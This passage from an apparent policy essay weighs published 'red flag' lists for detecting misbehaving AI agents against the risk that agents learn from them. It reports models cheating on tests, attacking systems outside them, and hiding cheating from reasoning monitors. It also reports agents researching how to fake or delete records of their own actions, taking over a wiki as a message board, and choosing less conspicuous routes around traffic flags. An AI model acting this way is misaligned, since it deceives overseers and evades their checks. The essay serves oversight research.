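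Firms should therefore estimate the rate in their own work, for instance by having someone read 200 randomly chosen runs. That sample is too small to distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent, but large enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 50. Whoever publishes the list could supply the other two numbers, the detection and false-alarm rates. Vaid's software for detecting cheats shows what is possible. In the first experiment, other AI models reviewed the cases it flagged without knowing the experimental condition, and confirmed 78 per cent as cheating. After a revision, the figure was above 99 per cent in the next six experiments. But the software checked for one kind of cheat in problems with a known fault, and a firm seldom knows in advance which of its tests is faulty.

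Serious incidents are so much rarer than cheating that ordinary flags are almost useless for finding them. When Anthropic searched its records for more cases like the four it already knew about, a first scan for signs of internet access returned 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A flag that misfired on 5 per cent of those transcripts would have left people with 460,000 to read. For half the final hits to be real, a reviewer that caught all four incidents could raise only four false flags in 9.2 million transcripts.

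### Objections to red flags for AI behaviour

The most obvious objection is that too few serious cases have been confirmed to support a typology. UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed some, but nearly all occurred during tests, and UK AISI sees no clear indication of similar behaviour in ordinary use. Users have made many complaints, but these are unverified. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, of which an AI classifier rated 121 severe. Like SARs, these are reports of suspicion, and some may describe users' own mistakes.

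This is a good reason not to send ordinary firms a list of signs of rogue agents. It is a weaker reason not to send one to developers and evaluators, who run the tests in which the known incidents happened and can check most of the conditions in an afternoon. Near misses are also more common than serious incidents, and UK AISI's case of 21 July shows how much one can reveal. But the supply of cases depends on disclosure. Moody reports that OpenAI agents also took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI apparently knew about it for months without disclosing it.

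Signs also go out of date with each generation of models. UK AISI found that models cheated in widely varying ways, with some searching the internet for solutions and others attacking systems outside the test. Its per-model cheating rates, reported by The Decoder, ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, with no clear link to capability. Behaviour can also change abruptly between versions. In peralice's test, a line telling the model that it was in a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the same line had barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. An evaluator who had learned from the older model that such labels don't matter, and so tested the newer one with the label, would have badly underestimated how often it cheats without it.

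Reviewing the entry at each model release would help keep it current, but major releases now come every few months and each review takes staff time. The entry should stay accurate longer if it focuses on things that change slowly. For example, an impossible task combined with open internet access has caused trouble with more than one model, whereas the wording of a model's reasoning may change with an update.

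Developers could also train their models on the list. If this stops the behaviour, the list has worked, but there is a risk that training removes only the signs. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which developers rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. An institute could similarly withhold part of its list, as financial authorities do with restricted versions of their red flags. If the published signs then became rarer after an update while the withheld ones did not, the developer had probably trained on the list.

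The models themselves may learn from published signs, an objection that has no parallel in banking. A public list can end up in the training data of every later model. No published case shows a model avoiding a sign because it had read about it. The Hugging Face agents came close to this when they researched ways to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed the scoring software would check how they had solved the task.

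This risk is greatest for signs that the model controls. UK AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Neither a model's reasoning nor its later answers are reliable enough for a red flag, even before the model has read the list. Outgoing traffic, new accounts and changes to other people's files are harder to hide, provided that the logs are kept on a system the agent can't reach. An agent that knew about the traffic flag could still choose a less conspicuous route, so publishing that flag has some downside.

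### Which risks suit the form

OpenAI's explanation of its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra distinguished two ways the model could cause severe cyber harm, through malicious use and through its own unauthorised actions. Typologies suit much of the malicious use because many people attempt fraud and intrusion, repeat what works, and leave traces with banks, software maintainers and the developers whose models they use. FinCEN's deepfake alert is already a typology of AI misuse, although it deals with only one crime.

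A typology works less well for biological misuse, because there is no series of known attempts to show what a suspicious order for laboratory supplies looks like. Suppose one customer in a million were planning an attack and a flag wrongly picked out 5 per cent of honest customers. Suppliers would have to investigate about 50,000 people to find that one. They might accept this if the check were quick and the danger grave enough, but the flag would need to be far more precise to justify refusing an order.

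Agent misbehaviour is in some ways better suited to typology reports than financial crime. A bank sees only a fragment of a launderer's scheme, but a firm that runs an agent can record everything the agent does on its systems. At least the milder forms of misbehaviour also recur often enough to study. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored use inside the company, after an initial review. It argues for emphasising staged release, live monitoring and incident handling over checks before release. The first three would also produce the cases that a typology needs.

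Typology reports are unsuited to a catastrophe without precedent, because red flags have to come from past cases. Smaller incidents may give some warning, as the attempted attack on the open-source project did, but only if the catastrophe develops from the same kind of behaviour. If it comes from an ability that no model has had before, the list will not cover it, and a firm that has checked every item may feel safer than it should. UK AISI wrote that the margin in several of its cases was narrow and rested on human vigilance. Limits on what an agent can reach, tests for dangerous abilities and the power to delay a release offer more protection against unprecedented risks, because they do not depend on the event having happened before.
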